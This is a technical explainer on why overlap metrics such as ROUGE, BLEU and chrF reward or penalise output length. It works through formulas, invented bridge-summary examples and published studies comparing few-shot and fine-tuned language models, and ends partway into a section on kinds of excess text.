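# Why ROUGE and other overlap metrics mislead when few-shot language model outputs are compared, and what length normalisation does about it

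## What do ROUGE and similar metrics measure, and why did output length become a problem?

ROUGE, BLEU and chrF automatically score machine-written text by counting the words or characters it shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. These overlap metrics became popular because human grading is slow. Lin introduced ROUGE in the 2004 paper *ROUGE*, and estimated there that even simple manual grading at one large summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours. BLEU had appeared two years earlier, for machine translation, for much the same reason. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, found 2,834 papers that report ROUGE. Researchers use such scores to rank models and to monitor a model during training, so a flaw in the score can change which model they pick.

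An invented example shows how output length affects ROUGE scores. Suppose the reference summary of a news article is "the city council approved a new bridge over the river". One model writes "the council approved a new bridge". Another writes the same six words and then continues with a different story, "heavy snow closed four schools in the north on Friday". Both outputs tell the reader the same thing about the bridge. ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, gives the short output an F1 of 0.75 and the long one 0.54. On recall, the long output scores higher, 0.70 against 0.60.

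### How the scores work

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "a new bridge" is a 3-gram. An n-gram in the output counts as a match if it also appears in the reference, but only as many times as it occurs there. These are called clipped matches. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues show why the cap is needed by scoring an output that repeats "the" seven times against "The cat is on the mat". All seven words would match without clipping, but only two match with it, so the output scores 2/7.

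Let M be the number of clipped matches, c the number of n-grams in the output and r the number in the reference. Then:

- precision: P = M / c
- recall: R = M / r
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2M / (c + r)

These are the ROUGE-N scores, where N is the length of the n-gram. In the bridge example, the reference has ten words. All six words of the short output match, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 6/6, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 is 12/16, or 0.75. The long output has sixteen words and seven matches, because the "the" in "in the north" matches the second "the" in the reference. Its precision is 7/16, its recall is 7/10 and its F1 is 14/26, or 0.54. The snow story is unrelated to the bridge, but it raised recall from 0.6 to 0.7 by matching one very common word.

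ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to word pairs. ROUGE-L replaces M with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the bridge outputs that list has six and seven words, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1. The two scores come apart when word order changes, as in an example from Lin. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of its four words with the reference, so both get a ROUGE-1 of 0.75. ROUGE-2 cannot separate them either, since each shares only the pair "the gunman". But the longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" for one and just "the gunman" for the other, which gives ROUGE-L scores of 0.75 and 0.5. (For summaries of several sentences, Lin takes each reference sentence in turn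 and pools the words that any output sentence matches in order.)

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall only. For ROUGE-L he gave a general formula with a weight β:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

Setting β to 1 gives F1. A very large β leaves only recall, and that is the setting the contest used.

BLEU starts from precision instead. It takes the clipped precisions for n-grams of one to four words, p₁ to p₄, over a whole test set, and combines them:

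BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the outputs are longer in total than the references, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are now the total lengths in words of the outputs and the references. Very short outputs can have high precision. Papineni and colleagues point out that the two-word output "of the" achieves perfect precision on both single words and pairs. Recall was the usual remedy, but BLEU allows several references per input, and an output that recalled all of their wordings would be a bad translation, such as "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU therefore penalises short outputs, but not long ones, because extra words already lower precision.

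The table gives the scores for the two bridge outputs. Each BLEU score is calculated with a single sentence as the whole test set. This shows how the arithmetic works but is not a sound way to judge a model, because Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to match human judgements only on average over many sentences.

| Score | Short output (6 words) | Long output (16 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.60 | 0.70 |
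| ROUGE-1 precision | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Real scores are much lower than these toy ones. On about 500 sentences of news, a human translator scored 0.35 on BLEU against four references and 0.26 against two. Overlap scores are therefore useful mostly for comparing systems under the same conditions, including output length.

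chrF measures the overlap of character runs instead of word runs, so it does not depend on rules for splitting text into words, which is why Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, used it alongside ROUGE on tasks in 14 languages.

### From fixed lengths to F1

The contest behind ROUGE was the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of shared tasks run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2004 the organisers cut every summary at a fixed size, 75 bytes for the very short ones and 665 bytes for the short ones, and gave no bonus for using less. NIST's *DUC 2004* page compares this to an application with a fixed space for a summary, where text beyond the limit is useless and unused space is wasted. Under that rule recall is a reasonable score, because no system can gain by writing more than the others.

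A limit in bytes still controlled length imperfectly, because it let systems fit in different numbers of words. Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014), in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, noted that this variation has "a noticeable impact on ROUGE scores", especially on recall. They cut all summaries to 100 words before comparing a dozen systems.

Neural summarisers arrived at about this point, and researchers at first scored them with the old protocol. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015) reports recall on the DUC data after a cut at 75 characters, to make recall "unbiased to length". A year later two groups changed the score. In *Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chopra, Auli and Rush (2016) kept recall for DUC but reported "the more balanced F-measure" on Gigaword, a large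 set of news sentences paired with headlines. The 75-character cut disappeared from headline scoring with this change, according to *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020).

In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) argued for scoring the full output with F1 instead of recall. Recall at a fixed length requires someone to choose the limit, which differs between datasets and makes results hard to compare. Recall without a limit "unfairly favors longer summaries". F1, they wrote, "can penalize longer summaries, while not imposing a specific length restriction".

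Their own DUC experiment shows how strongly the old protocol shaped what systems wrote. Their model normally finished a summary by producing an end token, a special symbol marking the end of the text. For DUC they blocked that token and forced the model to write exactly 30 words for every summary, because the scorer discarded anything past the limit and gave no credit for stopping early.

On Gigaword the model stopped by itself at about the right length. Its headlines averaged 7.8 to 8.3 words, depending on the version of the model, against 8.7 for the references, "without any specific tuning". This is probably why the switch to F1 looked safe. *SummaRuNNer* (2016), a paper on a system that picks whole sentences from an article, attributes the use of full-length F1 to the ability of neural models to learn when to stop. SummaRuNNer itself always picked three sentences, and its summaries had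 high recall and low precision, so F1 already suited it poorly because it could not adjust its length.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues wrote in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length* (2019) that the rest of the field followed "without further discussion". They tested the belief that F1 penalises long summaries and found it false for the range of lengths that neural systems typically produce. They proposed dividing each score by that of a random summary of equal length. By then full-length F1 was the normal way to report ROUGE, and Grusky still described it as standard in 2023.

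### Fine-tuned and few-shot models

Summarisers in 2016, and for several years afterwards, were trained on thousands or millions of pairs of inputs and references. According to Maynez and colleagues, the usual method was to first train a model on large amounts of text and then fine-tune it, meaning train it further on pairs from the task itself. Because fine-tuning includes many complete references, the model learns their typical length as well as their style.

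Most of these were encoder-decoder models, such as T5 and BART, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. GPT-3 and PaLM are decoder-only models, which have no separate part for reading the input and continue a single stream of text. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) calls the decoder-only design the "de facto" standard for large language models.

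Large decoder-only models made few-shot prompting practical. The user writes a prompt containing a short task description, one or more worked examples (exemplars) and the new input, and the model continues the text without further training. In the experiments of Maynez and colleagues, the summarisation prompt was "Summarize the following article:" with a single exemplar, because articles are long and the prompt had to fit into the model's input. The model's output length depends on that prompt and its general training. If it keeps writing after the answer is complete, as with the snow story above, the extra text is called overgeneration.

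A decoder-only model can be fine-tuned as well as prompted with a few exemplars, so its architecture doesn't determine how it is used. Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned such models by joining each input to its reference and training on the combined text, which let them compare the same model used both ways. On the English part of XL-Sum, where the task is to summarise a news article in one sentence, the largest PaLM model had a ROUGE-L F1 of 22.7 with one exemplar and 44.3 after fine-tuning (on a scale of 0 to 100). On E2E, where the model describes a restaurant from a list of its attributes, the gap was much smaller, 46.6 against 52.3.

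Fine-tuning doubles the ROUGE-L score on XL-Sum, but Maynez and colleagues do not take this to mean that it doubles the quality of the summaries. They warn that overlap metrics "are not calibrated for few-shot learning", and that anyone comparing few-shot with fine-tuned models needs human judges. They also used ROUGE scores on held-out data to choose which saved version of each fine-tuned model to test. The few-shot models had no such selection, which further favours fine-tuning in the comparison. A gap of 22 points could come from worse summaries, good summaries in different words, or outputs of a different length, and ROUGE-L combines the effects of all three in one score.

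## How does output length raise or lower an overlap score?

Extra text can raise or lower an F1 score, depending on how many of the extra words match the reference and how high the score was without them. The snow story lowered the bridge summary's score, but a different continuation, scored against a longer reference, could have raised it.

### The half-of-F1 rule

An output of c words with M clipped matches has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 2M / (c + r) against a reference of r words. Suppose the model goes on to write x more words, and y of them match. The score becomes:

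F1(new) = 2(M + y) / (c + r + x)

This is higher than the old score exactly when (M + y)(c + r) > M(c + r + x). Subtracting M(c + r) from both sides leaves y(c + r) > Mx, which rearranges to:

y / x > M / (c + r) = F1 / 2

The left side is the share of the new words that match. Extra text therefore raises F1 when that share is greater than half of the current F1, and lowers it when the share is smaller. An output with an F1 of 0.30 gains from any continuation in which more than 15% of the words match. The short bridge summary had an F1 of 0.75, so adding the snow story would have raised the score only if more than 37.5% of the story's words matched, and only one of its ten words did.

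The formula can also be written as a weighted average:

F1(new) = [(c + r) × F1 + x × (2y / x)] / (c + r + x)

The new score is a weighted average of the old score, with weight c + r, and twice the match share of the added text, with weight x. For the bridge summary this gives (16 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.20) / 26 = 0.54, as before. If a model keeps writing for long enough, the extra text has most of the weight, so the quality of the original answer hardly affects the score.

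The same threshold appears in classification, where F1 is a common score for classifiers, programs that accept or reject each item in a batch. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with accurate probabilities reaches its highest F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half that maximum. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5.

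They also point out that whether to accept an item depends on the rest of the batch. An item with a 10% probability is worth accepting if it is the most likely one in the batch. If all the others have a probability of 50% and the batch is large, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is half that, 1/3, and the same item should be rejected. Similarly, whether padding helps a summary depends on the summary's current score. Adding a sentence in which 15% of the words match raises the score of an output at 0.20 but lowers the score of an output at 0.40.

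If a classifier cannot tell items apart and gives each the same probability, it maximises expected F1 by accepting all of them. The equivalent for text is an output whose words match the reference at a constant rate p. Its F1 is 2pc / (c + r), where c is the output length and r is the reference length, so the score grows with every added word. In practice the match rate falls as the output gets longer, because clipping counts each word in the reference at most once. F1 peaks at the length where the match rate of the next words has dropped to half of the F1 score.

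### The same overrun in two settings

Two invented cases show how length can raise or lower an overlap score. In both, the model writes 40 words too many. One reference has 25 words, about the length of a long one-sentence news summary. The other has 55, about the average for CNN/DailyMail, a widely used set of news articles with summaries of several sentences.

| | 25-word reference | 55-word reference |
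| --- | --- | --- |
| Output before the overrun | 20 words, 10 matches | 40 words, 12 matches |
| F1 before | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Match share needed to raise F1 | 22% | 13% |
| Overrun | 40 words, 2 matches | 40 words, 8 matches |
| Match share of the overrun | 5% | 20% |
| Precision, before and after | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25 |
| Recall, before and after | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| F1 after | 0.28 | 0.30 |

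The overrun raises recall and lowers precision in both columns. Against the 25-word reference, precision falls much more than recall rises, and F1 falls by 16 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Against the 55-word reference, recall rises more than precision falls, and F1 rises by about 4 points.

The change in F1 depends on the starting score as well as the number of new matches. If the overrun against the 25-word reference had also matched eight words, F1 would still have fallen, from 0.44 to 0.42, because that output started from a higher score.

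### Why common words make inflation likely

A match share of 13% is a modest requirement for ROUGE-1, because very common words count as much as informative ones. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, sorted the matches behind ROUGE-1 scores by type of word. Stopwords, common words such as "the", "of" and "was", made up 54.6% of the matches for summaries from a 2008 summarisation contest and 48.4% for two neural models on CNN/DailyMail. Some versions of ROUGE leave stopwords out, but Deutsch and Roth note that researchers far more often keep them in.

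Any English continuation contains plenty of stopwords, but clipping limits the matches for each one to the number of times it appears in the reference. A ten-word reference may contain "the" twice, and a decent answer will already have used both. A 55-word reference contains many more stopwords, and a short or poor output leaves most of them unmatched. Inflation is therefore most likely when the reference is long and the score is low, because more words are left to match and the required share is smaller.

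Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, measured how much length alone changes a summary's score. They fine-tuned three models (BART, Longformer and T5) on three datasets: CNN/DailyMail, WikiHow (how-to articles paired with their key steps), and a set of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. They estimated how much each score changes when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length, for example from the 40th to the 50th, while the article and reference lengths stay the same. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.72 points on average.

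Longer summaries might score higher because they are better, so the analysis was repeated with the summaries shuffled so that each was paired with the reference for another article. ROUGE-1 still rose with length, by 0.46 points per ten percentiles. On WikiHow the increase was 1.43 points before shuffling and 0.86 after, and on Reddit it was 0.32 before and 0.30 after.

Length alone probably accounts for less than the roughly 60% of the length effect on CNN/DailyMail that the shuffled figure implies. A summary scores lower against an unrelated reference, so by the half-of-F1 rule, extra words need a smaller share of matches to raise its score. The experiment still shows that ROUGE-1 can rise with length when the summary and reference are unrelated. It covers only the range of lengths that fine-tuned models produce, so it doesn't capture the long overruns of a model that fails to stop.

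### The highest score that a given length allows

Length also limits how high a score can go. Let k be the output length divided by the reference length, c / r. If an output contains the complete reference plus other text, all r reference words match and F1 = 2r / (kr + r) = 2 / (1 + k). If the output is shorter than the reference, F1 is highest when every output word matches, which gives F1 = 2k / (1 + k).

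The table also gives the limits for recall and BLEU, where k is the total output length divided by the total reference length. When a set of outputs is shorter than its references, the brevity penalty limits BLEU to at most e^(1 − 1/k), even if every n-gram matches. When the set is longer, each n-gram precision is at most about 1/k, so BLEU is too.

| Length ratio | Highest F1 | Highest recall | Highest BLEU (approx.) |
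| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The highest possible F1 is the same for an output half as long as the reference and one twice as long. But the fine-tuned and few-shot models that researchers compare don't miss the reference length by equal factors. A fine-tuned model that writes 80% of the reference length can score at most 0.89. A few-shot model that reproduces the reference word for word and then continues to three times its length scores 0.50. The fine-tuned model beats that score if 57% of its words match, even if the matches are mostly stopwords and the summary misses the main point.

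The highest F1 a long answer can reach is especially low when the reference is short. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, ran 12 decoder-only models on five question-answering datasets. On TweetQA, a dataset of questions about tweets, the reference answers average 4.0 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those of one mid-sized model, Gemma-2-9B, average 44.8. At those lengths, even an answer that contains every reference token has an F1 of only about 0.16.

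Poddar and colleagues also report that instructing models to give only the minimal answer cut response length by up to 88% and improved quality, measured by ROUGE-L F1. The improvement is weak evidence of better answers, because removing the words around a correct answer automatically raises its score.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, whether they were right or wrong. Length explains much of this finding, because an output more than about 5.7 times as long as its reference cannot reach an F1 of 0.3. Studies that use such a cut-off to label answers as correct will therefore label any answer that long as incorrect, even if it is right.

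### Recall, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, chrF and BLEU

For M matches, output length c and reference length r, Lin's F score with weight β is (1 + β²)M / (c + β²r). Added text raises this score only if the share of it that matches exceeds F / (1 + β²), compared with F1 / 2 for F1. With β = 2, the required share is a fifth of the score. As β grows, the score approaches recall and the required share approaches zero, because appending text never removes existing matches and so never lowers recall. With β = 0, the score is precision, and the added text must match at a higher rate than the existing output, M / c. This threshold is always higher than the one for F1, M / (c + r), so precision is the hardest of these scores to inflate.

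Most implementations of chrF set β to 2. This may partly explain why chrF was more sensitive to length than ROUGE-1 on two of the three datasets in Guo and Vosoughi. On CNN/DailyMail, chrF rose by 1.33 points per ten percentiles of length, and by 0.95 with shuffled references. Unrelated words also share short runs of letters, which chrF counts as matches and word-based scores do not.

As with single words in ROUGE-1, added word pairs raise ROUGE-2 only if the share that match the reference is more than half the current F1. That share is lower for ROUGE-2 because its scores are lower, but unrelated text seldom has any pairs in common with the reference. None of the ten pairs that the snow story added to the bridge summary matched. In the shuffled experiment on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 rose by only 0.03 points per ten percentiles, against 0.39 with the right references. Off-topic padding therefore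 does little to raise ROUGE-2, and long off-topic text lowers it quickly, though extra sentences on the right topic can still raise it. WikiHow is an exception, with a rise of 0.44 points after shuffling, perhaps because instructions on different subjects share many stock phrases.

For ROUGE-L, appended text can only lengthen the longest common subsequence or leave it unchanged, so recall again never falls. Unlike ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L counts a new word only if it fits the reference's word order. The "the" in "in the north" counted for the bridge summary because the reference continues with "over the river" after "bridge". If the summary had already covered the river, a later "the" would normally have added nothing to ROUGE-L. The order requirement is weaker for summaries of several sentences, because Lin's sentence-by-sentence matching lets a late sentence match words from the beginning of the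 reference.

Adding words to an output that is shorter than its reference reduces BLEU's brevity penalty but usually lowers precision. The short bridge summary had a combined n-gram precision of 0.80 and a brevity penalty of 0.51. Adding the snow story removed the penalty but lowered precision to 0.25, so BLEU fell from 0.41 to 0.25. Once an output is longer than the reference, there is no penalty, and more words raise BLEU only if their n-grams match at a higher rate than the earlier ones, which is rare for text that follows a finished answer.

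### Measured curves

Sun and colleagues plotted ROUGE against summary length for four systems on the CNN/DailyMail test set. One system copies the article's opening sentences, another copies random sentences, and a third copies the sentences that TextRank, an older algorithm, rates as most central. The fourth is a neural model called Pointer-Generator. They ran the copying systems at lengths from 50 to 300 words and the neural model up to about 150 words.

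As summaries got longer, recall kept rising, even for random sentences, and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gently. Beyond 100 words, no system scored higher than it had with a shorter summary. The ROUGE-2 curves had the same shape. The 16 published and baseline systems that Sun and colleagues compared had average lengths between 43 and 85 words, all on the steep part of the curve. Over that range, the F1 of random sentences rose from 0.245 to 0.296 with no change in method.

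Schumann and colleagues scored the first n words of each source sentence as a headline. The reference headlines have about 8 words and the source sentences about 30. Researchers usually compared new systems with the first 8 words, but F1 peaked at about the first 18, which scored 4.2 ROUGE-1 points higher than the first 8.

Applying the half-of-F1 rule to these scores gives the share of added words that matched. The shares are approximate because the calculation below uses a reference length of 55 words for CNN/DailyMail and 8 for headlines, and treats average scores as if they came from one average output.

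| Text | Length in words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Share of added words that matched | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sentences, CNN/DailyMail | 43 to 85 | 0.245 to 0.296 | 21% | 12% |
| TextRank, CNN/DailyMail | 50 to 71 | 0.345 to 0.363 | 23% | 17% |
| Start of sentence, headlines | 7.9 to 9.8 | 0.214 to 0.230 | 18% | 11% |
| Start of sentence, headlines | 9.8 to 14.6 | 0.230 to 0.250 | 16% | 12% |

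The matched share has to exceed the needed share in every row, because the score rose and the rule is an identity. The size of the margin is more informative. For headlines it shrinks from about 8 percentage points to 5 as the text gets longer, and it should be zero at the peak near 18 words. F1 is about 0.256 there, so the score keeps rising until fewer than one new word in eight matches. The row for random sentences is very close to the invented case with the 55-word reference, where an overrun with a 20% match share added about 4 points.

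Both peaks lie at roughly twice the reference length. The limits in the previous table are highest at a length ratio of 1 because they apply to perfect outputs. At a ratio of 2 the F1 limit falls by a third, to 0.67, but these systems score less than 0.45, so the lower limit doesn't constrain them. A system that chose its words better would match the available reference words sooner and reach its peak at a shorter length.

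Schumann and colleagues found that differences in headline length had already distorted comparisons in the literature. Two earlier systems that needed no training pairs wrote about 15 words per headline and scored 23.2 and 24.7 on ROUGE-1, so they seemed to beat the 8-word baseline easily, which scored 21.4. But taking the first half of each sentence produces summaries of about the same length as theirs and scores 25.0, more than either system.

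Longer answers show the same diminishing gains. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) describes an experiment that cut a model's answers to fixed fractions of their length. ROUGE-L was 17.4 when the shortened answers averaged 18 tokens, 20.8 at 37 tokens, 23.4 at 93 and 24.4 at the full 187. The experiment also repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original. Repeating the 18-token text ten times raised ROUGE-L from 17.4 to 18.2. Repetition adds no information, but it gives common words more chances to match a long reference in the right order. The gain of 0.8 points is small next to the 7 points from the real continuation, so the score responded to content as well as length.

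Some of the rise in overlap scores with length is probably legitimate, because a longer summary usually contains more of what the reader needs. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how informative an article's opening sentences were as a summary. The average rating rose from 4.13 with a 50-word limit to 5.22 with a 110-word limit. Researchers go wrong when they credit a gain from length to a better method of choosing content, and Sun and colleagues proposed their normalised score to separate the two effects.

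These curves are a poor guide to what happens when a few-shot model overruns, because every word added in the news experiments came from the right article. More of those words match the reference, so the score falls slowly. If a 100-word summary has an F1 of 0.30 against a 55-word reference and the system writes 100 more words, F1 falls to 0.26 when 10% of the new words match. If the model has drifted to a different subject and has already matched most of the reference's common words, perhaps only 2% match, and F1 falls to 0.20.

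### How a few runaway outputs move the average

Researchers usually report ROUGE as the mean over all outputs in a test set. If a model doesn't stop on its own, its output runs to the token cap, the most tokens the evaluation allows. Each such output lowers the mean in proportion to the points it loses.

Suppose a test set has 100 inputs, each with a 25-word reference. A model that stops properly writes 20 words with 10 matches every time, for an F1 of 0.44. If five of the outputs instead run on to a cap of 200 words and pick up five more matches each, their F1 is 30/225, or 0.13, and the mean over the test set falls to 0.43. If 20 outputs run on, the mean is 0.38. The mean falls by the share of overlong outputs times the gap between the two scores, which is 0.31 here. Five overlong outputs in a hundred therefore lower the mean by 1.6 points, more than the 0.9 points between a neural model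 (0.392) and the first three sentences of the article (0.401) in the CNN/DailyMail comparison by Sun and colleagues.

In this example, the 95 normal outputs and the median score are unchanged. A reader who sees only the mean score cannot tell whether a model is slightly worse everywhere or writes equally good summaries but sometimes fails to stop. The average length is just as easy to misread, because the five runaways raise it to 29 words, a length ratio of 1.16, although 95% of the outputs are shorter than their references.

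Runaway outputs affect BLEU more, because Papineni and colleagues defined it on counts pooled over the whole test set, where each output counts in proportion to its length. The five runaway outputs contain 1,000 of the model's 2,900 words, about a third. They reduce single-word precision from 0.50 to 0.35. They also push the total length past that of the references, which removes the brevity penalty of 0.78 that the 95 short outputs would otherwise receive. The single-word score therefore falls from 0.39 to 0.35. The loss is greater with pairs and longer n-grams, since runaway text almost never matches those.

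## Why do few-shot models write more than the reference, and by how much?

To write each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end token, and picks one. It stops when it picks the end token or reaches the token cap. A few-shot model overruns when the end token is still improbable once the answer is complete.

### How models learn to stop

Fine-tuning data normally has an end token after every reference, so a model fine-tuned on 20,000 summaries gets 20,000 examples of where a summary ends. Pretraining gives a decoder-only model a much weaker signal, because the end token, if there is one, comes only at the end of a whole document. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes pretraining data in which one token in a thousand is an end token.

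A few-shot prompt usually adds no end tokens. The summarisation prompt used by Maynez and colleagues contained an article, its summary, a double line break and then the new article. Because the prompt shows a summary followed by a double line break and another article, the model is most likely to continue its own summary the same way, with an article it makes up. Maynez and colleagues cut each output at the double line break, which works only if the model reproduces it. They saw models break the format "a significant number of times" and occasionally write up to the maximum length.

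Li and colleagues at Baidu ran the cleanest test of the end token's role. They continued pretraining a model on 200 billion more tokens, and its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems with short answers, its score fell from 47.3 to 25.1. Yet on the 5,545 problems with a fixed set of possible answers, the output began with the right answer 69% of the time, up from 50%. In 63% of those cases the model then kept writing, and the scorer, which required an exact match, rejected nearly all of them. About 60% of the continuations opened with the marker that starts a new web page in the training data.

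The cause was a setting in the training code that ignored errors in predicting the end token. When Li and colleagues repeated the run with only that setting changed, the model began with the right answer just as often, but the share of right answers followed by extra text fell from 63% to 0.3%, and the benchmark score rose to 66.4. This was an extreme case, and a decoder-only model trained normally on the end token should overrun less.

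Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, made a similar comparison with GPT-2, an early decoder-only model. They fine-tuned a Chinese version, pretrained without an end token, in several ways on 1,615 school essays and had it complete other essays from their openings. For the last column of the table, they cut each output to the length of the human essay before scoring it.

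| Training of the Chinese GPT-2 | Outputs that end by themselves | Length ratio | BLEU, single words | BLEU after cutting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 1.42 | 33.6 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned without an end token | 0% | 1.39 | 38.1 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuned with an end token | 76% | 1.11 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Same, with a separator between paragraphs | 90% | 1.01 | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| Same, with a token ending every paragraph | 93% | 0.94 | 45.4 | 49.6 |

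Fine-tuning on the essays did not help the model stop until the training data included an end token. Adding an end-of-paragraph token helped further, probably because it follows every paragraph, including the last, so the model can learn that the end token only comes directly after it. Human judges preferred the endings of the model with both tokens to those of the model with only an end token in 66% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

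Most of the BLEU differences in this table come from length. Among the fine-tuned versions, BLEU ranges from 38.1 to 45.4 on the full outputs but only from 48.0 to 49.6 on the cut ones, so extra text accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap.

Bai and colleagues also fine-tuned a small English GPT-2, which had seen end tokens in pretraining, on about 199,000 stories. When they ended every paragraph with a line break, the fine-tuned model gave the end token a probability of only about 1 in 20,000 after the final paragraph. When they ended paragraphs with a newly invented token instead, the probability was nearly 1 in 2. In ordinary text, a line break nearly always has more text after it, and fine-tuning did not override that pattern. Few-shot prompts that separate exemplars with line breaks have the same problem. A model that writes the separator is very likely to go on to another exemplar,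 so the evaluator has to stop the generation.

### How long few-shot outputs are

Maynez and colleagues compared eight models on 27 tasks that involved either summarising text or turning structured data into sentences. They prompted four decoder-only models (LaMDA, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of PaLM) with a single exemplar. They drew exemplars at random from the training data and kept the prompts simple, because a prompt tuned to one model would favour it over the others. They fine-tuned six models, including both sizes of PaLM.

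Few-shot outputs averaged two to three times the length of the references, even after being cut off at the 95th percentile of reference length. Fine-tuned outputs averaged 80% of the reference length. The table shows ROUGE-L F1 for the largest PaLM on five of the tasks. In XSum, the model writes the first sentence of a news article. In ToTTo, it writes a sentence describing some cells of a table, and in WebNLG it puts a few facts into prose. The WikiLingua task here is to summarise Russian how-to instructions in English.

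| Task | One exemplar | Fine-tuned | Recall implied, one exemplar | Recall implied, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | 28.6 | 36.5 | 50% | 33% |
| XL-Sum (English) | 22.7 | 44.3 | 40% | 40% |
| WikiLingua (Russian to English) | 17.5 | 35.7 | 31% | 32% |
| ToTTo | 50.7 | 67.5 | 89% | 61% |
| WebNLG (English) | 54.7 | 58.0 | 96% | 52% |

The last two columns are rough estimates of recall. An output with an F1 of F and a length ratio of k has a recall of F(1 + k)/2, and the table applies this to the study's averages, with k = 2.5 for one exemplar and k = 0.8 for fine-tuning. On XL-Sum and WikiLingua, where fine-tuning doubles the F1 score, the two versions of PaLM would match about the same share of the reference. On XSum the prompted version would match more. Equal recall does not mean equal quality, but the difference in length alone could produce F1 gaps of this size.

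The implied recall for ToTTo and WebNLG is too high to believe. At a length ratio of 2.5 the highest possible F1 is 57, and PaLM scored 54.7 on WebNLG. Most outputs on that task were probably much closer to the reference length, with the excess coming from other tasks or from a few very long outputs. The 95% cut also makes such a high ratio doubtful. Average output length cannot exceed the cut, so a ratio of two or more is possible only where reference lengths vary a great deal, which is unlikely when every reference is one sentence. "Two to three times" is an average across all the tasks, so applying it to any one of them would be a mistake.

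Maynez and colleagues concluded that overlap metrics put few-shot models at a disadvantage because the metrics are sensitive to length, and they advised against using these metrics on few-shot results without length normalisation. However, they report that few-shot prompting "falls behind finetuning" based on scores that are not normalised for length, and their tables don't show how much of the gap would remain at equal length.

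Some of the gap between few-shot and fine-tuned scores would probably remain if the outputs were the same length. The study also used BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close an output is in meaning to the reference. The largest PaLM's BLEURT score on XSum was 46.9 with one exemplar and 55.5 after fine-tuning, and on XL-Sum it was 41.1 and 61.9. BLEURT does not count shared words, but it rated the same overlong outputs, so its scores can't fully separate length from quality either.

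### Does the architecture matter?

Decoder-only models overran the reference length when prompted but not when fine-tuned. All four prompted models in this study were decoder-only, and so were two of the six fine-tuned models, both of them PaLM. The average output of the six fine-tuned models was 80% of the reference length. If the two PaLM models had still written twice the reference length, the other four would have had to average 20% of it. The PaLM models also scored about as well as the encoder-decoder models, with the larger PaLM and T5 both getting 36.5 on XSum.

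Prompted encoder-decoder models can instead write less than the reference. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) prompted mT5, a multilingual version of T5, with two example translations. It often translated only the beginning of the new sentence. mT5 was pretrained to fill short gaps in text, so it was trained to produce only short pieces.

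Patel and colleagues worked around this by keeping only the first word of each output, adding it to the prompt and running the model again. They repeated this until the model produced a stop token, which they had placed after every example in the prompt. This method raised the BLEU score for Russian-to-English translation from 5.6 to 26.9.

Output length therefore seems to depend mainly on what a model learned to produce in training. Architecture matters indirectly, because developers usually pretrain decoder-only models to continue text and encoder-decoder models to fill gaps in it.

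### Four kinds of excess text

Few-shot models with no further training mostly write too much because they continue the pattern of the prompt. They invent another example or, like the Baidu model, start a new document. The snow story after the bridge summary is a case of this. The original answer is intact and usually ends at a visible boundary, such as a line break, so a simple rule can often recover it.

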